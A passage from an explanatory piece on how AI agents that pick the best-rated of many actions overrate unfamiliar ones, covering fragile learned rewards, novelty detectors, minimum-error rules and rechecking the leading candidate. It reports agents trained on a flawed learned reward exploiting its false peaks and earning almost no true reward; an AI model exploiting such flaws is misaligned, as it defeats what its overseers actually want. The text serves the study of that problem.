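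Because all the actions are equally good, the agent's forecast is wrong here but it loses no value. It does lose value if the actions differ. Suppose their true values vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 3, as the prior assumes. An agent that knew how large its errors typically were for all hundred actions would pick one worth about 8.4 on average. If it misjudges the size of its errors for ten of them, it expects about 12 and gets about 7.3.

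#### Learned rewards away from their data

The illustration assumes that some errors are underestimated. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, show how a search can meet such errors in practice. They trained networks to predict reward from comparisons between stretches of an agent's behaviour. One simulated environment had two rooms, and the true reward was for staying in the inner one. The agent whose behaviour was compared mostly stayed there, so the network learned little about the outer room and sometimes predicted a higher reward for places in it than for anywhere in the inner room.

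The original agent behaved well despite this. The researchers then froze the learned reward and used it to train new agents from scratch. Some did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five learned rewards, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Averaging lowers the false peaks because the networks rarely have the same ones. It doesn't help when they do, as with the ensembles of reward models whose members all overrated the same kinds of answer.

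The learned reward could also become less reliable when the original agent was more skilled. McKinney and colleagues let the original agent, a simulated running robot, practise longer between rounds of comparisons. It ran better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward ran worse. They suspect that the comparisons then came almost entirely from good running, so the reward network was trained on too few of the clumsy movements a new agent starts with. They did not find this effect in the simpler environments, and all their comparisons came from a formula instead of people.

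### Detecting novelty separately from value

An agent could use a separate detector to flag unfamiliar actions, regardless of how the agent rates them, and assume a larger error for those actions. The detector needs a collection of familiar cases and a measure of similarity that reflects what makes the agent's ratings go wrong. For example, a folder called "temp" in a hospital's system looks just like the hundreds that the agent has safely cleared elsewhere, but a scanner might store its images there until a doctor has read them.

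An agent's ordinary uncertainty estimate can't be relied on to detect unfamiliar situations. *Trust Issues* (2020) concludes that uncertainty estimation does not reliably detect unfamiliar data in patient records. A method that is well calibrated on distorted data also may not be the most uncertain about unfamiliar data. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, ensembles were the best calibrated on strongly distorted photographs, but temperature scaling gave the most uncertain predictions on images from an unrelated collection. They left dedicated detectors out of their comparison, partly because some need examples of unfamiliar data in advance, which an agent facing a new situation does not have.

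A detector also has to be very good to remain reliable when the agent searches through many options. Suppose it finds nine of the ten misjudged actions in the illustration, and the agent corrects their errors to 6. The remaining misjudged action is only 1% of the options, but the agent still chooses it about 24% of the time. If the detector relies on the same features as the error estimate, it will also tend to overlook the same differences.

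### Setting a minimum error

A simpler rule is to set a minimum on the error assumed for any action without precedent. In the illustration, a minimum of 6 solves the problem completely, because all hundred actions then get the same weight. With a minimum of 4, one of the ten misjudged actions still wins nearly 60% of the time.

The agent therefore has to know roughly how large its errors on new actions are, but it has no record of outcomes for the action in question. It could measure its errors on its first attempts at other actions. For this it needs a history of first attempts with known results, and the errors would have to be fairly similar across kinds of novelty. The experiments with language models give little reason to expect such similarity. The smaller model in *CALIBER* had a calibration error of 0.08 on one new subject and 0.30 on another.

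Too high a minimum might also lead the agent to pass over a good action because it wrongly classed that action as new. For action A in the earlier example, a minimum of 6 would reduce the adjusted value from 8.46 to 6.

The agent also lacks a clear prior for an unprecedented action, because the action belongs to no class with a known average and spread. If the agent assumes both a larger error and a wider spread of true values, the two changes can cancel in the shrinkage formula. Setting a minimum error therefore helps only if there is some reason not to widen the prior too.

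### Checking the leading candidate again

The agent can also collect new evidence about the action it is about to take. This focuses effort on the one rating that selection has probably inflated. In the illustration, the winning action is typically first rated about 14. A second rating with an independent error would average 5, the action's true value.

The gap of 9 between the two ratings suggests that the agent has badly underestimated its error. If the error really were 2, as the agent believes, the difference between two ratings would have a standard deviation of only 2.8, less than a third of the gap. If the agent ignores this and combines the two ratings, still assuming an error of 2 for each, it gets an adjusted value of about 8.8. As with split data, a forecast based on the second rating alone would be right on average.

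This works only if the agent knows that the new evidence doesn't depend on the same mistake. Suppose three-quarters of the error variance comes from something that affects both ratings, such as a misread file. The second rating then averages 11.9, and the typical gap shrinks to 2.3, which looks consistent with an error of 2. The check would confirm the agent's false belief about its own reliability. Asking the same language model again is likely to have this result, because much of the error recurs between a model's answers. Looking up which programs have opened the folder in the past month is more promising, because the answer comes from outside the model.

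The agent must also keep count of its checks. Suppose it acts only if a candidate's second rating exceeds 9, the value of a safe standard repair, and otherwise moves on to the next candidate. If the error is 6, an action truly worth 5 passes this test 25% of the time. If the agent checks up to ten such actions, the chance that one passes is about 95%, and selection then inflates that action's second rating just as it inflated the first.
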